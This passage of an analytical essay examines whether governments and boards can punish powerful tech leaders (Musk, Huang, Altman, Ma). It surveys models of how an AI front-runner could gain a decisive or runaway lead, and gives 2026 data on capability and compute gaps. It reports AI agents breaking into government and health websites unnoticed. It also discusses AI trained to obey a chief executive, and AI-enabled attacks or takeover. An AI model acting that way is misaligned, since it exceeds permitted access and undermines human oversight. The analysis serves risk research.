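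SpaceX may yet face a penalty. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported on November 21 that Congress could block money for SpaceX systems unless the administration and Musk disclosed who gave the order (*SpaceX предупредили о возможной потере финансирования из-за ограничений на Украине*, 2026). This is weak evidence because Russian media have an obvious interest in quarrels between Ukraine and its suppliers. The report also describes only a warning, not yet a penalty.

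By Musk's account, SpaceX punished a customer for breaking the terms of service. Ukraine had used the service for four and a half years without such a dispute. Daniel Newman, who heads the technology research firm Futurum Group, told Newsweek that armies now subscribe to capabilities instead of buying equipment, and that "subscriptions come with a landlord". Newman thinks a company may set limits, but only in the contract and before the operation starts. Anthropic's demand for assurances was closer to that standard than a change of speed in the middle of a war.

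Many more customers would depend on a leading AI company for a service it controls. If a government runs its tax system or air defense on one company's model, it cannot easily punish the company for breaking a promise by cancelling the subscription, and the company can restrict the service faster than the government can find another.

### Jensen Huang at Nvidia, November 2026

Huang co-founded Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in 1993 and had run it ever since. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies suspected a businesswoman close to Huang of passing information to Beijing. China denies it. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of shipping restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies the accusation. On November 8 Huang apologized to employees for having been unfaithful to his wife, and reports of relationships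 with two Nvidia employees followed within days. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" the affair had compromised national security or company secrets (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*).

Nvidia's board quickly opened an inquiry, on November 8, and expressed confidence in Huang, but he resigned four days later. In those four days, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. Huang owned about 3.6 percent of the company, so he lost over $20 billion on paper. The other shareholders bore the remaining 96 percent of the loss from his conduct and its punishment.

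On an earnings call the following week, Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. But Trump and thousands of people who signed an online petition wanted him back. Vice President Vance and two cabinet members lobbied the directors. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for Huang's return. On November 23, 11 days after the resignation, the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Nvidia said that input from senior levels of the US government had satisfied the directors that his return posed no national security risk.

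Trump said afterwards that he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*. He argued mainly that Huang would be hard to replace. He said it was "a threat to lose" Huang, who might have gone to a Chinese company, and that the case differed from other corporate scandals because of the "vast amount of knowledge in his brain". Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, add that Trump had staked the country's economic growth on AI and worried about the falling stock market.

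Nvidia's shares rose 34 percent on the day Huang returned, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 4.7 percent. If his return caused the whole rise in Nvidia's shares, investors valued the company without him at about three quarters of its value with him. Although some of the rise may have had other causes, such as relief that the White House was on the company's side, few boards have had such a clear estimate of what it costs to punish someone.

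Affection and self-interest may also have played a part. Huang advised the White House and gave money for Trump's new ballroom. At the end of 2025 Trump held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million. The White House says outside managers run these investments without direction from the president.

Some penalties remained after the reversal. The inquiry continues, Jones remains chair, and Nvidia has set up a committee on national security and export controls and is looking for its first chief compliance officer. Members of both parties in Congress reacted angrily, as Mascaro and Jalonick (2026) describe in *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*. Huang appeared before a Senate committee on December 3. The next day an investor sued the directors, claiming they had breached their duties by taking him back, according to The Straits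 Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026). The suit resembles the punishment required in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, where players must also punish those who fail to punish.

### Promises without an enforcer, and suits without a promise

Huang was also among some 20 executives and investors at a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, where the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to Görgen, it encourages companies to put controls on the training of models, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences"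 for breaking the agreement but did not say what they would be.

Nobody has the job of enforcing this promise. A board could act on a bad report, but the OpenAI and Nvidia cases show how hard it is for a board to stand firm against its chief executive. Nobody has committed to a penalty in advance either, and such a commitment mattered in the experiment by Aquino and colleagues.

Misconduct is also hard to detect, and companies that mainly oversee themselves will not always know about the incidents they should report. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of two US government bodies without the company noticing, and Transluce, an independent research lab, found the intrusions. OpenAI learned in August that another of its agents had broken into an Australian health portal, but it did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

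State attorneys general can sue companies without the president's permission. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida had done so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Suits like these can take years, and a company of OpenAI's size can afford a large fine. But a state can collect damages without finding someone new to run the company, as a board must when it dismisses a chief executive. Damages also pay the punisher, a feature Farrell and Maskin favor in their theory.

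The suits could make voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a company advertises a commitment and then secretly breaks it, a state may be able to argue that the company deceived its customers. A court would still have to agree, and a company can word a promise so vaguely that a breach is hard to prove.

### Being hard to replace and being liked

| Case | Main punisher | Speed | Main cost | Did it hold? | Hard to replace? |
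|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **East India Company** | Parliament | 85 years | Trade monopolies, then rule over India | Yes | At first, but less so over time |
| **Jack Ma** | Chinese state | 10 days to block the listing, 27 months to end control | Control of Ant and most of its value | Mostly | No |
| **Sam Altman** | OpenAI's board | One meeting | A board seat for under four months | No, 5 days | Yes |
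| **Anthropic** | Pentagon and president | Days, then months in court | Government business | Partly, courts split | Less so as rivals came in |
| **Starlink** | Poland and Ukraine, in words only | Immediate protest | No clear penalty so far | No penalty to hold | Yes |
| **Jensen Huang** | Nvidia's board | 4 days after the apology | Job for 11 days, closer oversight | Mostly not | Yes, according to Trump and investors |

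In these cases, punishments lasted when the punishers could manage without the person or company they punished. Punishing a company head brings less benefit if the head is popular, because fewer people want them gone, and does more damage if they are hard to replace. That damage can grow with the company until even people who dislike the head would rather keep them than suffer it.

Being hard to replace seems to have protected company heads better than being liked. Many young Chinese had admired Ma and called him "Daddy Ma", but his companies could run without him, and his punishment lasted for years. Musk had few supporters in Kyiv or Warsaw by October 2026, but Ukraine needed the satellites, and its government responded to the slowdown with requests. Altman and Huang were both popular and hard to replace, so their returns don't show which mattered more.

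Two cases can't establish that, and they differ in other ways. Ma faced a one-party state that could ignore courts and shareholders. The American government was best placed to punish Musk, but it may have approved of the slowdown. It would be better to compare many company heads in one country who broke similar rules. Madhani and Rugaber name three who lost their jobs over relationships, at McDonald's, BP and Intel. None of them returned, and none of those companies lost close to a quarter of its value when they left. If the pattern is real, company heads whose departure would do the most damage should keep their jobs after scandals more often than equally popular ones whose departure would do little.

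Leaders can protect themselves by being hard to replace. Huang had led Nvidia for 33 years without a clear successor, and whatever the reason, this made him harder to remove. Svolik's established dictators become safe by weakening the people who could overthrow them, but a company head may only need to avoid training a deputy. An outside offer also strengthens a leader's position. Altman had an offer from Microsoft, and Trump feared that Huang would get a Chinese one.

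This protection would probably be strongest for a lab leader when the company is furthest ahead, which is also when a betrayal could do the most harm. Competition weakens it, as when the Pentagon found it easier to punish Anthropic once other companies could supply similar models. Close rivals therefore help to restrain a lab leader even if they never retaliate themselves.

Of these people, only the East India Company's conquerors tried to seize power over a country. A president who forgives an affair might react very differently to an attempted coup, so the cases are better evidence about smaller betrayals.

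These cases are also a biased sample, because people hear about a case only when somebody reacts. Suppose companies break 100 promises, outsiders notice 10 of them, and 7 of those lead to a penalty. Anyone counting the known cases would conclude that 70 percent of broken promises are punished, when the true figure is 7 percent. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a leader who keeps a promise out of fear never makes the news, so successful deterrence goes uncounted. Researchers could run a fairer test by listing the commitments that AI companies have published, checking which ones the companies kept, and then finding out who responded to the breaches.

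## Models of how far a front-runner could pull ahead

Governments can still punish even the largest AI companies. They might lose that power if AI speeds up AI research, because a front-runner's small lead could then become very large before anyone else catches up. Several models address when this would happen and whether others could still stop it once it had begun.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in ability

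Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top AI companies have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now.

Suppose one company follows another along the same path, three months behind. If research speeds up tenfold, the follower is still three months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in those three months as it would in 30 months at today's pace.

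Cotra thinks that if a company is a few months ahead around the time AI matches human AI researchers, there is a good chance it would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. The police and the military might then need the company's AI to protect them from that same AI. If the company had trained the model to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. The short essay doesn't model any of this, and Cotra says much depends on how fast AI improves after it matches human researchers.

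One remedy would be to keep several companies level with each other. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a tighter race would leave less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would have to verify that companies followed both rules. The first rule would let rivals and governments use the same AI researchers as the leader, but a customer who can afford a thousand copies would still be weaker than a company that runs a million.

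### The software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on existing hardware. It could move quickly because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centers take years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

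AI researchers improve software, which makes it possible to run more AI researchers. But new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The *returns to research effort*, written r, measure the strength of the first effect relative to the second. If r is above 1, the first effect is stronger and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

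Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the areas the 90 percent range includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware.

At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

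On the same figures, a fixed three-month lead produces a growing gap in software quality, measured by how much research a given amount of computing power can do. The leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the follower's at the start. If the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, the leader's software is about 15 times as good by month 17.

This calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, which it does not. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still below the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

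### What would slow an explosion down

AIs that do research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. If experiments can stay small, a company can make up for scarce computing power with more and better thought, but if only experiments at the scale of the largest models are informative, millions of extra researchers will mostly be waiting for computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labor can replace computing power. In the paper's baseline model, labor replaces it easily enough for an intelligence explosion, but in the version based on frontier-scale experiments, it does not. The data fit both models, so the question remains open.

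Other obstacles are just as hard to measure. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay all the others. In fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from slow physical experiments. A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how capable the researchers are.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on this last kind of delay. He calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor the *generation time*. Many models of an intelligence explosion imply infinite ability at a finite date. In the 4.5-month example, ability would become infinite after about 19 months, because the ever-shorter doubling times add up to a finite total. Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, ability can grow extremely fast but stays finite, no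 matter how large each improvement is.

He considers a minimum very likely, and describes an explosion in phases. Growth speeds up while AI takes over from human researchers, continues at a high but steady rate, then levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling might be the limit of what intelligence can do, or it could be much lower, such as the limit of current chips or available training data.

A front-runner's relative lead grows only while growth is accelerating. Suppose both companies reach the steady phase and double their software's ability every month. A company three months ahead then has software eight times as good as its rival's, and that ratio stays constant until the leader reaches the ceiling. The rival gets there three months later, and the lead is gone. An explosion on its own would therefore give the leader a large but temporary advantage, which it would have to turn into something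 more durable before the others caught up.

Ord still thinks that self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. Chan and colleagues warn that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They add that companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not see much of this happening.

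### RAND's model of two competing blocs

An advantage in software becomes an advantage in wealth only if the leader puts it to use. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this step. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself, so that no realistic policy lets the follower restore the balance in time. The term doesn't imply that the leader can command others.

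The model has a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap x measures how good each side's AI is, the deployment gap z how widely it uses that AI, and the hardware gap h how many chips and data centers it has to run it. All gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means that the two sides are equal, 1.6 is a fivefold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows (with simplified letters):

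change in x = ax + uz

change in z = bz + qx − k(z − h)

change in h = ch + my

The letters a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means that the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader. The other letters connect the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (u), and better AI is easier to sell and use (q). The term with k applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, and h then replaces z in the first equation. The income gap is y, and m is how much faster a richer leader builds hardware.

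When hardware is plentiful, the leader's advantage dies out if two conditions hold:

a + b < 0 and ab > uq

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20 percent a year on their own, so a and b are both −0.2 and ab is 0.04. If u and q are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below ab, and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, above ab, and the lead grows. A front-runner can therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion if use improves the technology and better technology increases use quickly enough.

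A shortage of hardware can hold back the follower more than the leader. It slows the leader at first, but a leader that is already richer can build data centers faster, use more AI, learn more and become richer still.

Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive a, which makes the technology lead grow by itself. The second condition then always fails, because b is negative throughout the simulations.

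### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started with temporary advantages that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half of the runs investment responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half slowly. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Follower catches up | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income lead reaches 100-fold |
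|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| **3 months** | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| **24 months** | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| **24 months** | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme leads more common but hardly changes how often the follower catches up. Catching up depends on the feedback between the gaps, which is the same however the race began. In the middle group of runs, the leader's income after 20 years averages only about 1.3 times the follower's, and a follower that close could still do a lot of damage.

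Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold lead, 96 percent had a positive value of *a*. Almost all the others depended on the feedback loop between income and hardware.

The table's figures of 39 to 62 percent depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not estimates of the real chance that one side becomes a hundred times richer than its rival. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made more than 60 percent of the draws explosive by construction. The upper limit of 0.50 is also based on guesses. Sytsma started from how much automation might speed up software progress, then assumed that half of that progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting gap between the two sides. If only a tenth remained, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.2.

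The results depend heavily on the range from which a is drawn. Only runs with a negative a can converge, and somewhat more than half of those did. If the range had been −0.30 to 0.10, a quarter of the draws would have been explosive, and the follower would have caught up in roughly 40 to 47 percent of all runs instead of about 21 percent. The simulations are therefore better evidence of which mechanisms matter than of how likely any outcome is.

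The model also keeps every value constant for 20 years, whereas in Ord's phases *a* would be positive while the explosion accelerates and negative after the leader reaches the ceiling and others catch up. Sytsma acknowledges that the follower might copy faster when it is further behind, which would make runaway leads rarer and leave some of them very large but stable. The model has only two sides, so nobody can form an alliance against the leader, and neither side can respond with force.

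### Punishing a leader that is already ahead

In the part of the report most relevant to later punishment, Sytsma tested what happens when the follower acts late. Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold lead, went back to when the lead was fivefold, and let the follower respond from then on.

One response, *full-stack denial*, combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of new hardware. The other, *ecosystem containment*, uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar barriers to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each one prevented the hundredfold lead within the 20 years:

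| Response | Strength | Explosive runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-stack denial** | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| **Ecosystem containment** | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it still delayed the hundredfold lead by an average of 1.3 years in the explosive runs and 6.9 years in the others. In explosive runs, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower used it early, and less often the larger the lead was when the follower acted.

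Suppose a front-runner treats these figures as its own odds. Under strong denial, it would still have an 88.5 percent chance of a hundredfold lead in an explosive case, but only a 7.2 percent chance otherwise. With the starting numbers used earlier, an attempt at decisive control is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 14 percent. The same threat would therefore deter this front-runner in the non-explosive case and be nearly useless in the explosive one, though the comparison is loose because a hundredfold income is not total control.

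Both figures need some caution. The one for the non-explosive group rests on only about 82 runs. The poor result in the explosive group follows partly from the model's assumptions, because even strong denial lowers a by just 0.06, while a can be as high as 0.5. In most of these runs, the lead therefore still grows by itself under strong denial. Sytsma did not simulate a blockade or sabotage that stopped the leader's research altogether.

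Even the explosive runs take about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold lead in income. That is far slower than the takeoff Cotra worries about, and it would leave time for several elections and many lawsuits. But incomes can lag well behind technology, so a leader might be able to use its AI against others long before it was a hundred times richer.

These policies also respond to the size of a lead, whether or not the leader has broken a promise. A front-runner that expects the same export controls regardless of its behavior has no reason to behave well. To deter a betrayal, the follower would have to hold back its strongest measures while the leader keeps its word and use them at once if the leader breaks it. Sytsma's results suggest that the follower can wait when the lead grows through ordinary investment. When AI improves itself, waiting may leave the follower unable to act.

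### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers a front-runner that attacks nobody but grows faster than everyone else. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop it.

When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output stay the same. Davidson's argument needs growth that accelerates as an economy gets larger. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on building more workers, who produce more output. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives *hyperbolic* growth:

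Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the output at the start, and k sets the speed. Here is an invented example with two blocs that don't trade with each other, with k set to 1/1,200:

| Year | Output of the larger bloc | Output of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc becomes almost irrelevant even though its output nearly triples. The formula gives infinite output in year 20, so it can't hold for long, and Ord's objection to infinite growth applies here. If both economies eventually settle at the same fast growth rate, their shares stop changing. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

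The first difficulty is trade, because countries that trade with each other grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a trading bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead of the rest. Davidson considers this achievable. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

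But this difficulty protects the rest of the world only if it forms a bloc. The states that Qin conquered were together stronger than Qin, but they let it defeat them one at a time. A front-runner could similarly divide other countries by offering them separate trade deals.

No country can produce everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward, and if its economy doubled at least once a year, it would soon recover. It could use the prospect of a quick recovery to demand better terms, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

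### Whether copying can keep up

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that the leader has to invent new technology, while followers can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting what others had discovered. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 partly by copying and improving American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, even a graph of the results made similar systems much easier to build.

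The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because it would be very profitable. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company would therefore earn more by helping German factories build robots than by refusing to work with them, and the robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales, making the country poorer in order to gain a larger share of world output. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance determined to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

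Sytsma cites a contrary 2019 argument by Kokotajlo that even gradual, continuous progress in AI can produce a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that leaks, spying and reverse engineering take people time, which may not shrink when the leader speeds up. If it takes a year to copy a product and the leader is progressing ten times as fast as today, the finished copy will be ten years out of date by today's standards. Secrets might also become easier to keep, because a company whose AI does the research has fewer people who could leak them.

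One objection is that followers will have AI too. If their AI makes copying five times as fast, a product that took a year to copy takes about ten weeks, and the copy is behind by two years of progress at the old pace instead of ten. Followers might also use the same AI as the leader, if several companies compete to sell it. Once the software explosion levels off, everyone can get equally good AI, possibly before most of the new factories and robots are built.

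So a lot depends on what AI the followers have in the meantime. If it is only slightly worse than the leader's, diffusion speeds up along with invention, and Kokotajlo's argument is much weaker. If they have nothing comparable, it is hard to see how they could keep up by copying. A leading lab that is thinking about breaking a promise therefore has a reason to stop selling its best model abroad, though the customers it cut off would notice.

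### Why a winning bloc might not stay together

Davidson's last objection is that people may choose never to form a bloc that outgrows everyone else if they foresee that they could be in the losing group next time. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. This is the same backward reasoning as in the final-period argument, but here it leads to restraint. Outgrowing everyone else would not be a final period for members of the winning bloc, because they would still have to deal with each other.

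Davidson sees several ways around this problem. People sometimes take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. AI might help countries make binding commitments never to split again. He finds two other answers more persuasive. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. The second answer leaves a similar problem within the country, where citizens would have to worry about what the government does once it no longer needs them.

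A lead in output could also be temporary because others can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader might use its lead to claim resources in space before others do. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an advantage that nobody could copy. That would come close to an absorbing state in game theory, but only if other countries did nothing while the leader took nearly everything.

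### One company against the world

Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors, then keep it by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging rivals. It would also need machines to build and move things.

The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories, roads and equipment. No company could buy more than a tiny part of that, so to pull ahead it would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson assumes, generously, that the company starts with $1 trillion of this capital and has nine months before somebody else catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months, which is more than everyone else combined.

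The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If each doubling took six weeks, the company would have only about $90 trillion after nine months. If each took a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. Davidson bet against the scenario on that basis.

Davidson later added a correction saying that the relevant AI is the kind that exists just after the software intelligence explosion, which would be far more capable than the first AI to match humans. Better AI could design machines that copy themselves faster, so he now finds it more plausible that a company could manage it. He gave no new probability and kept the essay's overall verdict that it is plausible but unlikely.

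A company is better suited to this than a country in one respect, because it can decide centrally which products not to sell. But it would have to do all of it without its home government stepping in, and the plan would be hard to keep secret. A company can hide a better model in its data centers for months, but not factories worth $100 trillion. The government would have strong security reasons to intervene long before the ninth month, though its ability to do so would depend on how much the company's AI had already weakened or captured it.

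### Attacking before others can defend

A front-runner might not wait to outgrow anyone. Philosophers have modeled a contest between advanced AI systems using three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long the follower needs to prepare a defense, and how far the follower is behind. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defense time

If the follower is three months behind and needs one month to prepare its defense, the leader has four months to prepare an attack. The leader can therefore win even if an attack takes more than three times as long to prepare as a defense.

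The speed of AI progress doesn't appear in this condition because the leader and follower both have to go through the same development, so its length cancels out. This supports Kokotajlo's view that progress doesn't have to be sudden for a lead to be decisive. But the cancellation assumes that the attack takes equally long whether progress is fast or slow. With slow progress, a three-month lead brings only slightly better AI, which could take years to overcome an army or a well-defended computer network.

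In the model, the leader also chooses whether to attack, and weak punishment encourages attempts, as in the break-even formula. More rivals make an attack less attractive because the leader has to defeat all of them. If the leader had an independent 80 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only about 33 percent of the time.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also favors restraint. A company that suspects a rival has a better model in its data center has to fear that the rival would beat it if it attacked, so it gains more by preparing a defense. This restrains only leaders who recognize how little they know about their rivals' capabilities.

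## How large the gaps between AI developers are in 2026

Most models of a runaway lead start from a gap of a few months, which matches measurements from 2026. Judging by released AI models, the leading American companies are two or three months apart, and the best Chinese and downloadable models are roughly three to seven months behind them. Computing power is spread much less evenly.

### The top three companies

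The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's lead of about 3 points equals two to three months of progress.

Even that small lead kept changing hands. These models set the record over six months:

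| Release date | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

Google's lead in February lasted two weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat the old record on February 5, but OpenAI released a slightly better model the same day. With leads this short, a lab leader can hardly count on still being ahead when an attempt at decisive control is ready. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 155.8 to 167.5, includes the best estimates for both rivals.

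### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them and can't take those files back. This matters for later punishment because if a front-runner stopped selling its best AI, any government or rival with enough chips could still use the best open-weight models.

On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind by May 2026. The lag is longer on some narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives about seven months for understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months for hacking skills (October 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,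 analysis finds* (2026). The longer lag in hacking is worrying because hacking is one of the likelier ways for a front-runner to attack others.

The newest figure suggests a smaller gap. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (December 4, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model. But it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

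A model can have a short lag and still be far from the frontier, because analysts measure lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same level, and the leaders have improved since then. In June, for example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

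Something similar probably explains Epoch's estimate from May. Its four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At 14 points a year, closing that gap takes about seven months.

### The United States and China

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index report for 2026 found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026).

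Percentages like this are hard to interpret. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored less than 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro in April, but that gap was nearly 8 points, or more than six months of progress at the recent pace.

The gap shown in a company's own results depends on which competitor its model is compared with. In July, Moonshot published results for an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 35 tests that Moonshot had chosen. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

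I can't find a clear trend since 2024 in any of this.

 

The top three companies have stayed within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag grew by a month, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. But the change could be noise, because Tech Jack Solutions reports a 90 percent range of 7 to 11 points for the later gap, which includes the earlier estimate of 7.

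A month of lag now means a larger gap in scores than it used to. Since September 2024, models that reason at length before answering have raised the top score by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't. A four-month lag is therefore a gap of nearly 5 points, rather than the 2 it would be at the slower pace.

### Who has the computing power

Analysts compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used in December 2025, from disclosures about electrical power, financial filings and studies of data centers:

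| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| **SpaceXAI** | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

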